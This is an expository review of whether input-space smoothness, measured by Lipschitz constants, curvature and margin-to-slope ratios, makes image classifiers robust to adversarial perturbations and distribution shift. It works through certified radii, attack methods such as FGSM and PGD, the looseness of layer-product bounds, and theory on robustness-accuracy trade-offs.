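# Does a smoother input-space loss landscape improve robustness to adversarial attacks and out-of-distribution inputs?

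## What input smoothness and robustness mean, and how each is measured

An image classifier is a function that takes a picture's pixel values as a list of numbers and returns a score for each class. The class with the highest score is its prediction. Neural networks classify test pictures very well when those pictures resemble their training data. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues reported that a change too small for a person to see can make such a network give a wrong answer. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example, and a procedure that searches for one an adversarial attack. Accuracy also tends to fall without an attack when the pictures come from somewhere new, such as another camera or hospital.

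A model is smooth in input space when a small change to its input causes only a small change in its output or loss. Smoothness is a possible remedy for adversarial attacks, which use small input changes to cause large effects, and for failures on out-of-distribution inputs. Smoothness and robustness can each be measured in several ways, and a result for one pair of measures often does not hold for another.

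### Loss over inputs and loss over weights

A trained classifier's loss measures how bad its prediction is for a picture x with correct label y. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to y. The input loss landscape is how the loss varies with the picture when the model's weights are fixed, while the weight loss landscape is how it varies with the weights when the pictures are fixed. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) separates the two in these terms, but much of the literature uses "flat" without specifying which landscape.

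The loss landscape over inputs is different from the loss landscape over weights. In a network built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero, multiplying the weights of one layer by 10 and dividing those of the next by 10 doesn't change any output. This rescaling changes the shape of the weight landscape but leaves the input landscape unchanged. For this reason, *The Curvature Rate λ* (2025) describes flatness over the weights as not intrinsic to the function.

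*Interpreting Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) compared two copies of a ResNet, a common type of image network, one trained normally and one trained against attacks. Both reached about 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Under attack, the first network's accuracy fell to 0.0% and the second's to 44.71%. The loss looked wide and flat for both networks when plotted over the weights, but when plotted over the input it showed a narrow, steep valley for the ordinary network and a broad floor for the robust one. These plots show only two-dimensional slices of the loss for one pair of models, so they illustrate the distinction between weight and input smoothness more than they prove anything general.

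Later work found that the two landscapes are related, but the relationship varies. *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression* (2021) argues that training against attacks flattens the loss over inputs but sharpens it over weights. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) claims that data augmentation, which trains on altered copies of the data, flattens both. *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2025) derives a link from flatness over the last layer's weights to robustness against input changes, but only in the immediate neighbourhood of each input. Evidence about flatness over weights is therefore at best indirect evidence about smoothness over inputs.

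### Slope and curvature

The input gradient is a list with one entry per pixel, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that pixel changes. Its length is the steepest slope of the loss at x. Computing the gradient takes only one backward pass through the network, but it describes the slope only at x.

The Lipschitz constant L covers all points. It is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs, or in symbols the smallest L for which

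‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖ for every x and x′.

A local Lipschitz constant is the same ratio with both inputs restricted to the neighbourhood of one image. Luo (2025) states in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* that, for a function with a single output on a convex domain, the Lipschitz constant equals the largest gradient length in that domain. The largest gradient length found by sampling inputs is therefore a lower bound on the constant.

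A guarantee requires an estimate of the Lipschitz constant that can be too high but never too low. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) note in *LiST* that computing the exact constant of a neural network is NP-hard, which in practice rules it out for large networks. People instead compute a Lipschitz bound, a provable upper limit on the constant, usually by multiplying the constants of the separate layers. This bound can be far too high because the direction that one layer stretches most may not be the one that the next layer stretches most. A bound can differ from the constant even for a single component. Earlier literature gave 1 for the sigmoid, a common S-shaped function, but Luo shows that its constant is ¼, so 1 is a valid bound that is four times too large.

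Curvature is how fast the slope changes. The Hessian, a table of the second derivatives of the loss with respect to pairs of pixels, describes the curvature in every direction. The size of its largest eigenvalue is the strongest curvature at that input, and the largest such value over all inputs is the smoothness constant.

The term "smoothness constant" is confusing because a function with a high smoothness constant is rough. In *Towards Better Generalization via Distributional Input Projection Network*, Hao, Lu and colleagues (2025) propose DIPNet, a network that adds random noise of a learned size to the input of every layer. They promise a smoother loss landscape in the abstract and later write that DIPNet can "reduce the smoothness of models". Both statements mean the same thing, because the theorem behind the second is about a lower maximum of the Hessian's norm, which means a lower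 smoothness constant and therefore a smoother function.

Slope and curvature together say roughly what a small change δ does to the loss. With g for the gradient and H for the Hessian,

loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

Low curvature doesn't guarantee robustness when the slope is unknown, so the middle term can't be dropped on the assumption that training has brought the gradient to zero. Opazo (2026) argues in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* that dropping it undermines the robustness guarantee that Walter and colleagues derived from flatness. Training at best brings the average gradient over the data set to zero, and the gradients of single examples can cancel without being zero themselves. Opazo's counterexample has three training points at the same input, two with one label and one with the other. At the best possible weights, moving the input from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss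 on a correctly classified example by more than 210 times what the curvature-only formula allows. The arithmetic holds when checked by hand.

### Budgets, and an example with two features

A robustness figure means very little without its norm and perturbation budget. The norm is the way the size of a change is measured, and the budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make in that norm. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an L∞ budget lets the attacker alter every value at once as long as none changes by more than ε. On CIFAR-10, a common choice is ε = 8/255 in L∞, or 8 steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and changing all of them by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.7.

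Now let a classifier tell class A from class B using two features, and let the score of A minus the score of B be

m(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5.

The input (2, 1) belongs to class A. The margin m is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. At this input, m = 6 + 4 − 5 = 5, which is positive, so the classifier is right. The gradient of m is (3, 4) everywhere and has length √(9 + 16) = 5, so the Lipschitz constant of m in the L2 norm is 5.

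The attacker flips the label by pushing the margin m below 0. Moving directly against the gradient does this over the shortest Euclidean distance, lowering m by 5 per unit. A step of length 1, (−0.6, −0.8), leads to (1.4, 0.2), where m is exactly 0, and any step beyond that gives B. With an L∞ budget of ε, the attacker lowers both features by ε, which reduces m by 3ε + 4ε = 7ε, so the label flips just past ε = 5/7, or about 0.71.

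The 7 is the sum of the absolute weights, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used to explain adversarial examples in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. With n features and an average absolute weight of w, an L∞ change of ε can shift the score by as much as εwn. This shift grows with n even when ε is fixed, so in a picture with thousands of pixels, many invisible changes can add up to a large change in the score. They tested a linear classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. At ε = 0.25, on pixels that run from 0 to 1, its error rose to 99%. A linear classifier's scores have no curvature, so curvature alone can't explain adversarial vulnerability.

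Multiplying the three numbers in m by 10 changes no prediction. It does change nearly every measure of smoothness (the loss here is log(1 + e^−m), the two-class form of cross-entropy):

| Quantity at the input (2, 1) | Original | All numbers × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 5 | 50 |
| Lipschitz constant of the margin (L2) | 5 | 50 |
| Length of the loss gradient at this input | 0.033 | about 10⁻²⁰ |
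| Smoothness constant of the loss, over all inputs | 6.25 | 625 |
| Smallest L2 change that reaches the boundary | 1 | 1 |
| Smallest L∞ change that reaches the boundary | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The second classifier is much rougher than the first as measured by its two constants, but its loss is almost perfectly flat at this input, and it is exactly as robust as the first. A Lipschitz constant therefore has to be read together with the margin, because the margin divided by the constant gives a distance within which the prediction is safe. A nearly flat loss at one input may only mean that the model is confident there.

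High confidence can also flatten the loss when the prediction is wrong. In the original classifier, the curvature of the loss is 0.17 both at a margin of 5 and at a margin of −5, where the prediction is confidently wrong. Walter and colleagues find that their measure of flatness over the last layer's weights depends on confidence in the same way. They also observe that attacks on trained networks often push inputs out of sharp regions and into flat regions where the network is confidently wrong.

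### Attacks and robust accuracy

For a deep network nobody can read the smallest harmful change off the weights, so researchers search for it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step: compute the input gradient of the loss and move every pixel by ε in the direction that raises it,

x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss).

This is the worst possible L∞ change for a two-class linear model like the one above, but it is only a guess for a deep network, because the slope at x may poorly predict the loss a little further away.

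Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind, recomputing the gradient at each one and moving the image back inside the budget if it leaves. It usually starts at a random point within the budget, and is often run from several such points. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered. They conjectured from this that no attack based on gradients alone would do much better.

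AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, runs a fixed set of attacks and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail. The set includes versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, and one attack that uses no gradients. The gradient-free attack is useful for testing defences whose gradients mislead the attacker, a fault known as gradient masking.

Accuracy under a particular attack at a given budget is the empirical robust accuracy. Clean accuracy is the same count on unmodified test pictures. True robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that the model classifies correctly under every change within the budget, and it can't exceed the empirical figure, because an attack may miss a harmful change that exists. Certified accuracy approaches from below. It counts only the pictures for which somebody has proved that no change within the budget does harm, for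 instance from the margin and a Lipschitz bound, and a loose bound will fail to cover some pictures that are in fact safe. Chiron and colleagues write the result as a chain:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy.

Suppose that out of 100 pictures, a proof certifies 40 as robust and an attack fails to break 55. The true number of robust pictures is between 40 and 55, and the 15 in between are undecided. A stronger attack can lower the upper limit and a tighter bound can raise the lower one, without any change to the model. When two papers report different robustness for similar networks, the difference may therefore come from the attack or proof they used.

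Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues state the aim as

min over weights of the average over (x, y) of [ max over allowed δ of loss(x + δ, y) ].

At each training step, PGD searches for a δ that gives a training image a high loss, and the optimiser then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image. This lowers the input loss landscape around the training images, but the effect is weaker around new ones. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* reports one CIFAR-10 run with 84% accuracy under attack on the training set and 43% on the test set, so researchers should measure smoothness on test inputs.

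### Corruptions, natural shifts and worst cases

A distribution shift occurs when test inputs come from a different distribution than the training inputs. Such test inputs are called out-of-distribution (OOD). The term covers very different kinds of change. Image corruptions are degradations such as blur, sensor noise, fog or heavy compression, and a benchmark can produce them by applying a filter to an existing test set. In a natural shift, the images themselves are new, as when a wildlife model is tested on camera-trap photos from another forest, or a medical model on patients from another population. The new images are not filtered versions of the old ones, and the distance between them is usually far greater than any perturbation budget used for attacks. Robustness to both kinds of shift is measured by accuracy on the shifted set, which is best compared with accuracy on the original set.

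A worst-case perturbation differs from both because a person or algorithm chooses it to do damage. Random noise of the same size does much less harm. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that noise with an average of zero is as likely to push the score up as down, so its many small effects mostly cancel, while an attack makes them all push in the same direction. Training on random noise is also poor preparation for an attack. After ordinary training, their network for handwritten digits had an error of 89.4% under FGSM. Training with random noise within the same budget left the error at 86.2% in one variant and 90.4% in another, while training on FGSM examples reduced it to 17.9%.

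Papers don't always separate these categories. Hao and colleagues add Gaussian noise to training images "to simulate natural distribution shifts" and then measure accuracy on clean test images. By the definitions above, this is a corruption of the training data, so a good result isn't evidence that the model handles images from new cameras or new places.

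## Why a bounded slope protects a prediction

A bound on slope guarantees that small enough perturbations, even worst-case ones, cannot change a prediction. In the two-feature example, dividing the margin by the Lipschitz constant gave a safe distance of 1. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) applied the same idea to deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, where they reported adversarial examples. They bounded how much each layer can amplify a change in its input, and noted that small bounds rule out adversarial examples but large bounds don't imply that any exist.

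### From slope to a safe radius

Let F(x) be the vector of logits, the class scores that a network computes before converting them into probabilities. Suppose that F is L-Lipschitz in the L2 norm. For an input x with correct class y, any other class j, and a perturbation δ, let a and b be the changes that δ causes in the logits of y and j.

1. All the logit changes together have length at most L‖δ‖, so √(a² + b²) ≤ L‖δ‖.
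2. The lead of y over j shrinks by b − a, which is at most |a| + |b|. That sum is never more than √2 times √(a² + b²), and it reaches this value when |a| = |b|.
3. The lead therefore shrinks by at most √2 L‖δ‖. It was at least the margin M to begin with, so it stays positive as long as

‖δ‖ < M / (√2 L).

The argument covers every rival class, so no perturbation smaller than this radius changes the label. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama proved the result in this form in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018). The result also holds for a wrong prediction, with the predicted class in place of y, which is why certified accuracy counts only correctly classified pictures.

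With M = 1 and L = 2, the radius is 1/2.83, or about 0.35. The usual L2 budget for certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 36/255, or about 0.14 on pixel values from 0 to 1. A perturbation of that size lowers the margin from 1 to no less than 0.60, so the prediction is certified at that budget. The radius doesn't cover the common L∞ budget of 8/255, which allows an L2 change of up to about 1.7. Pictures from a new camera usually lie even further away, so distribution shift needs a different kind of bound.

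The √2 allows for the worst case, in which the correct logit falls as much as the rival logit rises. But logits often move together. If brightening a picture raises all of them equally, F changes but the margin doesn't. Tsuzuku and colleagues therefore also give a bound on each difference between two logits directly, using the last layer's weights.

### The ratio of margin to slope

Dividing all the logits by 10 lowers the margin from 1 to 0.1 and L from 2 to 0.2, so the radius stays at about 0.35. Rescaling likewise left the two-feature classifier equally robust. Chiron and colleagues make this point about temperature scaling, a standard way to correct a model's confidence by dividing its logits by a constant. Temperature scaling can make the confidence more accurate, but it doesn't change any certified radius.

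A function that gives the same output for every input has a Lipschitz constant of 0, the lowest possible. No attack can change its label, but on ten equally common classes it is right only 10% of the time. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, cite this function as the reason a Lipschitz bound alone is no defence.

A training method therefore has to target the ratio M/L. Tsuzuku and colleagues choose a desired radius c and add √2cL to the logit of every wrong class before computing the loss. The correct class then still has the highest logit only if M > √2cL, which is the same as a certified radius above c. Shrinking all the logits doesn't help the network meet this condition, because M and L shrink by the same factor. They note that for an extremely large c the constant function becomes the best solution, but this doesn't show how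 much accuracy must be lost at a moderate c.

### Steep slopes away from the data

Because the Lipschitz constant also covers inputs far from any real picture, it can be large even when every data point is safe. Suppose that inputs are single numbers, with examples of class A between 0 and 1 and examples of class B between 3 and 4. Let m be the score of A minus the score of B, and compare two classifiers:

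- The steep one has m = 1 up to 1.99 and m = −1 from 2.01 onwards, with a straight line in between. The slope of that line is −100.
- The gentle one has m = 2 − x everywhere.

Both switch from A to B at x = 2, so they make the same predictions. An attacker who starts from x = 1 has to move by 1 in either case. The global constant of the gentle classifier is 1, and it certifies the full distance of 1. The global constant of the steep classifier is 100, and it certifies only 0.01. (No √2 is needed here, since m is already a difference of scores.)

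Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, raised this objection to global constants. The ideal robust classifier, in their view, is roughly constant over large regions with sharp transitions between the classes, and a global constant measures only the transitions. Their guarantee uses the slope near the input. Let m be the lead of the predicted class over one rival, and choose a distance R. The prediction can't switch to that rival within a radius of

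min( R, m(x) / largest gradient length of m within distance R of x ).

The proof adds up the slope along the straight line from x to x + δ, so the lead can't fall by more than the length of that line times the steepest slope on it. The safe radius can't exceed R, because the slope bound only holds within R of x. The final guarantee takes the smallest radius among the rivals, using the R that makes it largest. For the steep classifier at x = 1, the slope is zero everywhere within R = 0.99, so the safe radius is 0.99, almost the true distance.

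The formula is exact for linear classifiers. For an L∞ budget, the gradient's size is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, which gives 5/7 in the two-feature example. Hein and Andriushchenko assumed a differentiable classifier, which excludes ReLU networks, whose slope jumps wherever a unit switches on or off. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) extends the guarantee to any Lipschitz classifier, including ReLU networks.

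A local guarantee is difficult to obtain because it requires bounding the slope at every point in the neighbourhood. Hein and Andriushchenko did this for kernel methods, which compare an input with stored training examples, and for networks with one hidden layer. Their local bounds were up to 8 times smaller than the global ones. They say the computation grows rapidly with more layers.

Sampling points near an input takes less computation than proving a bound on the slope there, but it doesn't guarantee that the bound holds. Khan and colleagues train a network on noisy copies of each training image and penalise it wherever its internal representation changes too fast. They prove that if the representation is L-Lipschitz near an input, and the classifier on top tolerates changes of up to r in the representation, then the whole model tolerates changes of up to r/L in the input. But random noise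 can miss the direction in which the representation changes fastest, so they describe their measured robustness as empirical rather than certified.

Steep slopes can also occur close to the data. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) reports local constants that are large only in a small neighbourhood around each sample, with a maximum about a thousand times the constant computed empirically. The output can change at that rate over a very short step, but the rate drops quickly as the step gets longer. So even an accurate local constant may greatly overstate how much a perturbation of realistic size changes the output.

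### What curvature adds

Instead of bounding the slope over a whole neighbourhood, one can combine the slope at x with a limit on how fast it changes. Let g be the input gradient of the loss at x, β the smoothness constant and ε the L2 budget. At distance s from x, the gradient differs from g by at most βs, so the loss rises by at most ‖g‖ + βs per unit of distance. Adding this up from s = 0 to s = ε gives

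loss(x + δ) ≤ loss(x) + ε‖g‖ + ½βε².

This is a true upper limit for every δ within the budget, unlike the earlier approximation with the Hessian at x. If it keeps the cross-entropy loss below ln 2, about 0.69, the model predicts the correct class for every such δ, because it gives that class a probability above one half.

Suppose the loss at x is 0.1, the gradient has length 0.1 and ε is 0.5. With β = 1, the loss can't exceed 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.125 = 0.275, so the prediction is safe. With β = 100, the last term alone is 12.5, so the bound is too loose to show that the prediction is safe.

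The loss can reach the upper limit of 12.65, but it doesn't have to. A loss of 0.1 + 50t² at distance t from x has β = 100 and a gradient of zero at x, yet it passes 0.69 at a distance of about 0.11. An attack that uses only the gradient at x, such as FGSM, has no direction to move in and fails, even though a harmful change lies very close. This is why Tsuzuku and colleagues warn that the gradient's size at a data point gives a false sense of security.

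One weakness of the second-order bound is that it depends on the scale of the logits. For the two-feature classifier at (2, 1), it certifies a radius of 0.46. Multiplying the three numbers in m by 10 reduces this radius to 0.047, while the true distance and the Lipschitz radius both remain 1.

Many networks also have no finite smoothness constant β. In a ReLU network, the slope jumps when a unit switches on, so the curvature there is infinite. Tsuzuku and colleagues object to certificates that need this constant because, they say, it is usually unavailable or infinite. The Lipschitz certificate still holds when the slope jumps, as long as the slope is bounded on both sides.

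### Why nobody computes the exact constant

A ReLU network with one hidden layer is linear wherever the set of active units stays the same. Its slope there is W₂SW₁, where W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices of the two layers and S keeps the active units and sets the others to zero. The Lipschitz constant is the largest norm of this product over the sets of active units that occur. There are up to about a million such sets with 20 hidden units, and up to about 10¹⁵⁰ with 500.

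Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether the Lipschitz constant is below a given number, even for these two-layer networks. They showed that a fast method for this problem would also give a fast way to minimise a concave quadratic function over a hypercube, which is known to be NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no algorithm finds the constant of every such network in time polynomial in its size. The theorem concerns the hardest networks, and the constant is easy to find for some others. Scaman and Virmaux find it by grid search when the input has at most about five numbers, but a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072.

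### How layer products grow with depth

The usual substitute is the bound from Szegedy and colleagues, which multiplies the largest stretch of each layer. ReLU itself never stretches a change, so it adds a factor of 1. A small example shows how loose the product can be. One layer doubles the first of two coordinates and halves the second, and the next layer halves the first and doubles the second. Each has a largest stretch of 2. For positive inputs the two layers cancel, so the true constant of the pair is 1, but the product is 4. Repeating the pair makes the gap worse:

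| Number of layers | True constant | Product bound | Radius certified by the product, at margin 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 1 | 16 | 0.044 |
| 10 | 1 | 1,024 | 0.0007 |

The true constant would certify a radius of 0.71 at every depth.

The bound on the slope is also large for real networks. Szegedy and colleagues computed the largest stretch of each of the eight main layers of AlexNet, a 2012 image network, and got values between 2.75 and 11. The product of all eight is about 793,000, even without the normalization layers. A picture with a margin of 10 would then have a certified radius of about 0.000009.

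Scaman and Virmaux estimated how much the product of the layers' individual bounds overestimates a network's maximum slope. In their idealised case, each layer stretches one direction far more than any other, and these directions are random from layer to layer. The product is then too high by a factor of about π for every ReLU layer, or about 100 for five linear layers with ReLUs between them. They regard this as the most their tighter method, which bounds consecutive layers in pairs, could improve on the product. In a real network, the layers' most-stretched directions aren't independent, and the other directions also matter.

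Tsuzuku and colleagues measured how loose the product bound was for a small convolutional network after ordinary training. The bound was about 39.9 times their estimate of the true global Lipschitz constant. That estimate was 1.13 times the local one, and the smallest attack they found was 1.82 times the radius implied by the local estimate. Nearly all the looseness in this network therefore came from multiplying the layers' constants, and little from using a global constant. The 1.13 may be too low, though, because they estimated both constants from the largest gradients they could find, and such a search can miss a narrow, steep transition between classes.

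Theory for untrained networks gives a similar result. *Parseval Networks* (2017) warns that a network's Lipschitz constant can grow exponentially with depth. But *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) proves that in very wide networks with random weights and no bias terms, the true constant grows only like √(1 + ln D), where D is the number of hidden layers. Going from one hidden layer to ten raises this expression from 1 to about 1.8. By a standard result on random matrices, each added layer can stretch its input by a factor of up to about 2.8, so the same nine layers multiply the product bound by more than 10,000. The theorem doesn't give the constant of a trained classifier, because training changes the weights.

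### What a product bound can't express

A natural remedy for a loose bound is to train the network so that the product itself is small. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, argue that this restricts the network too much. They first show, in favour of Lipschitz constants, that if examples of different classes are always more than c apart, some function with Lipschitz constant 2/c classifies all of them correctly and keeps doing so under any change smaller than c/2. The gentle classifier above is a case of this with c = 2.

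They report that 95% of CIFAR-10 images are at least 4.58 away in L2 distance from the nearest image of another class. That would allow a radius of 2.29, about sixteen times the usual perturbation budget. But their function works by measuring the distance to stored examples, and they expect it to do poorly on new images. They show that a function with a small Lipschitz constant can fit the data robustly, but leave open whether training can find one that also generalises.

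Huster and colleagues object to the product bound. The function |x| has Lipschitz constant 1, but they prove that any ReLU network computing it has a product bound of at least 2 in the L∞ norm. The network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) reaches this minimum. To prove it, they add up the sizes of all the changes in a function's slope, plus the absolute slopes at its two ends, and show that this total is at most 2k for a network with product bound k. For |x|, the slope changes by 2 and the ends contribute 1 each, so the total is 4 and k must be at least 2.

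The gap between the product bound and the true Lipschitz constant widens for functions that go up and down repeatedly. The slope of a sine wave changes by a total of 4 in every full wave, so a network that closely approximates ten waves needs a product bound of about 20, although the sine also has Lipschitz constant 1. Training a network to keep its product low therefore discourages it from learning such functions, even though their low Lipschitz constant makes them smooth in the sense that matters for the certificate.

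A matrix's L2 norm can exceed its L∞ norm. For example, the column (1, 1) has an L2 norm of √2 and an L∞ norm of 1. Huster and colleagues claim the opposite when they argue that the limit also applies to the L2 norm, so their argument fails. Their conclusion still holds for |x| in networks with one hidden layer, where the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the same minimum of 2.

Their experiments fit the theory. They trained networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a penalty on the product. Strengthening the penalty increased the certified radii at first, but beyond some point it lowered accuracy on unmodified digits without increasing the radii further. Results were similar on training and test digits, and extra layers helped little. They take this as a sign that the networks were too restricted to fit the data well.

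One possible reply is to train the network until its bound is nearly tight. Tsuzuku and colleagues' training method reduced the ratio of the product bound to the estimated global constant from 39.9 to 1.42. This doesn't refute Huster and colleagues, because training can also tighten the bound by excluding the functions for which it is loose.

Another option is to let the logits grow. Chiron and colleagues note that fixing L at 1 often prevents a network from producing large margins, and that recent work compensates with a temperature in the training loss. But rescaling multiplies the function and its bound by the same number, so the bound for |x| is still too high by a factor of two.

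Huster and colleagues also examine a better bound, which treats two layers jointly and takes the largest slope over all combinations of active units. For |x| it gives exactly 1, the true maximum slope. But it includes combinations that no input can produce, and it can still be arbitrarily loose for functions that oscillate.

Replacing ReLU with a unit that sorts two numbers, larger first, removes the gap between the product bound and the true constant for |x|. The first layer turns x into the pair (x, −x), sorting gives (|x|, −|x|), and the last layer returns the first entry. Each step has an L∞ stretch of 1, so the product bound is 1, which equals the true constant.

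## Whether a smooth classifier must lose accuracy

Extreme smoothness reduces accuracy, as the constant function shows. Theorists disagree about whether the moderate smoothness needed to protect predictions at the usual perturbation budgets also reduces it. Some have proved that for certain data every accurate classifier is fragile, and others that for well-separated data an accurate and robust classifier exists. These theorems are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about the data. The dispute is about which assumptions fit real images and whether training can find the classifiers proved to exist.

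### One reliable feature and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a two-class problem in which robustness unavoidably reduces accuracy. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals y in 95% of cases and −y in the rest. Every other feature is drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small, so each is only weakly related to the label.

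With 900 weak features and η = 0.1, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 54% of the time. But the average of all 900 has mean 0.1y and a standard deviation of 1/30, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. The first feature is right 95% of the time, so a classifier trained for accuracy will rely on the average.

An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.2 can shift every weak feature by 0.2 against the label. This moves the mean of their average from 0.1y to −0.1y, and the accuracy of its sign falls from 99.9% to 0.1%. The first feature is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.2 can't change its sign, and a classifier that uses only this feature keeps its 95% accuracy under attack.

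No way of combining the features avoids the conflict. If the first feature is correct for 950 of 1,000 inputs and misleading for the other 50, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes at most 10 mistakes. It therefore classifies at least 40 of the 50 misleading inputs correctly, which requires following the weak features instead of the first one. After the attack, the other 950 inputs look exactly like misleading inputs from the opposite class, so the classifier follows the weak features on at least 80% of them too and gets those wrong. At most 190 of the 1,000 inputs (19%) are still classified correctly. For a clean accuracy of 96%, the same argument limits accuracy under attack to 76%. More training data doesn't help, because the conflict is in the distribution itself.

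In terms of the ratio of margin to slope, both scores have an L∞ slope of 1, but the typical margin is 1 for the first feature and only 0.1 for the average. The result also depends on the norm. In the L2 norm the average has a slope of just 1/30, so its typical distance from the boundary is 3, against 1 for the first feature. An attacker with an L2 budget of 0.5 leaves the average with 99.4% accuracy and the first feature with 95%, so at that budget the more accurate classifier is also the more robust one. (The L∞ attack above has an L2 length of 6.)

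### Errors near the boundary

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

The natural error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without an attack. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within the perturbation budget of its decision boundary. If a classifier gets 10 pictures out of 100 wrong, and gets another 30 right that lie within the budget of the boundary, its robust error is the sum of the two, 40%.

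This equation holds for every classifier, so it can't by itself establish a trade-off. Moving the boundary away from correctly classified pictures lowers the boundary error and may leave the natural error unchanged. Zhang and colleagues show the conflict with a separate example. They cut the interval from 0 to 1 into stripes as wide as the budget ε and alternate the labels from stripe to stripe. A classifier that follows the stripes has no natural error, but every point is within ε of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A constant classifier has a natural error of 50% and no boundary error, so its robust error is 50%, the best possible here.

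Their training method, TRADES, minimises the sum of an ordinary classification loss and a second term that measures how much the output can change between x and the worst input within the budget. The second term doesn't involve the true label, so it penalises only roughness. In the striped example, weighting this term heavily leads to the constant classifier, and weighting it lightly leads to the striped one. This trade-off arises because neighbouring stripes touch. If the classes lay further apart, one boundary could make both terms small.

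### How far apart the classes are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured this distance on four image datasets, including SVHN, which contains photographed house numbers, and a restricted ImageNet with broad classes such as "dog" and "fish". For each image they found the nearest training image with a different label, in the L∞ norm on pixel values from 0 to 1. The smallest distances were these:

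| Dataset | Between training images of different classes | From a test image to a training image of another class | Usual budget ε | Smaller distance divided by ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 | 3.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 | 6.8 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 | 7.4 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 | 36 |

Two classes can both be safe from perturbations of size ε only if they are more than 2ε apart, and all four datasets meet this condition. SVHN is closest to the limit, with its classes 3ε apart. That figure excludes three of the 73,257 training images because they were very noisy or were duplicates with conflicting labels. Restricted ImageNet also contained a few such images.

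Yang and colleagues then proved that separation is enough. Suppose that any two examples from different classes are at least 2r apart. Give each class i the score

fᵢ(x) = (distance from x to the nearest member of class i) / r,

and predict the class with the lowest score. A picture of a cat has a cat score of 0, and every other score is at least 2. By the triangle inequality, a step of length s changes the distance to any set by at most s, so each score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r. After a step shorter than r, the cat score is still below 1 and the others are still above 1, so the prediction stays correct.

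With the CIFAR-10 distance of 0.212, r is 0.106, more than three times the usual budget. At the usual budget, the cat score rises to at most 0.29 and the others fall to no less than 1.71. The theorem is stated for a local Lipschitz constant, but the inequality holds everywhere, so the global constant is also at most 1/r. Huster and colleagues had already obtained the same constant in the form 2/c, where c = 2r.

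Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off isn't intrinsic to image classification. They argue that the example of Tsipras and colleagues doesn't apply to real images because its classes aren't separated. Its normal distributions have no outer limit, so any input could belong to either class.

But their measurement couldn't have detected this. If we drew 50,000 examples from the distribution above, with 900 weak features, the closest pair would typically be about 3 apart in L∞ distance, which is 16 times the budget of 0.2. This is because two examples with different labels differ in each weak feature by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1.4, and the L∞ distance is the largest of the 900 differences. The sample is better separated than CIFAR-10 by the nearest-image test, yet no classifier is both accurate and robust on the distribution it came from.

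Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem concerns whole distributions, while they measured distances only between samples. They correctly reply that close pairs from different classes must be rare if none appear in the test sets. But such pairs are just as rare in the example from Tsipras and colleagues, and accuracy conflicts with robustness there anyway. The measured distances refute the simplest case for a trade-off, that images of different classes nearly coincide, but the most accurate classifiers may still depend on many weak cues that an attacker can reverse.

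### What a 1-Lipschitz network can represent

*Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) shows that a classifier can have complicated decision boundaries even when its Lipschitz constant is bounded, which refutes another common argument that smoothness must reduce accuracy. Dividing a network by its Lipschitz constant makes it 1-Lipschitz and, like the logit rescaling described earlier, changes neither its predictions nor its true robustness.

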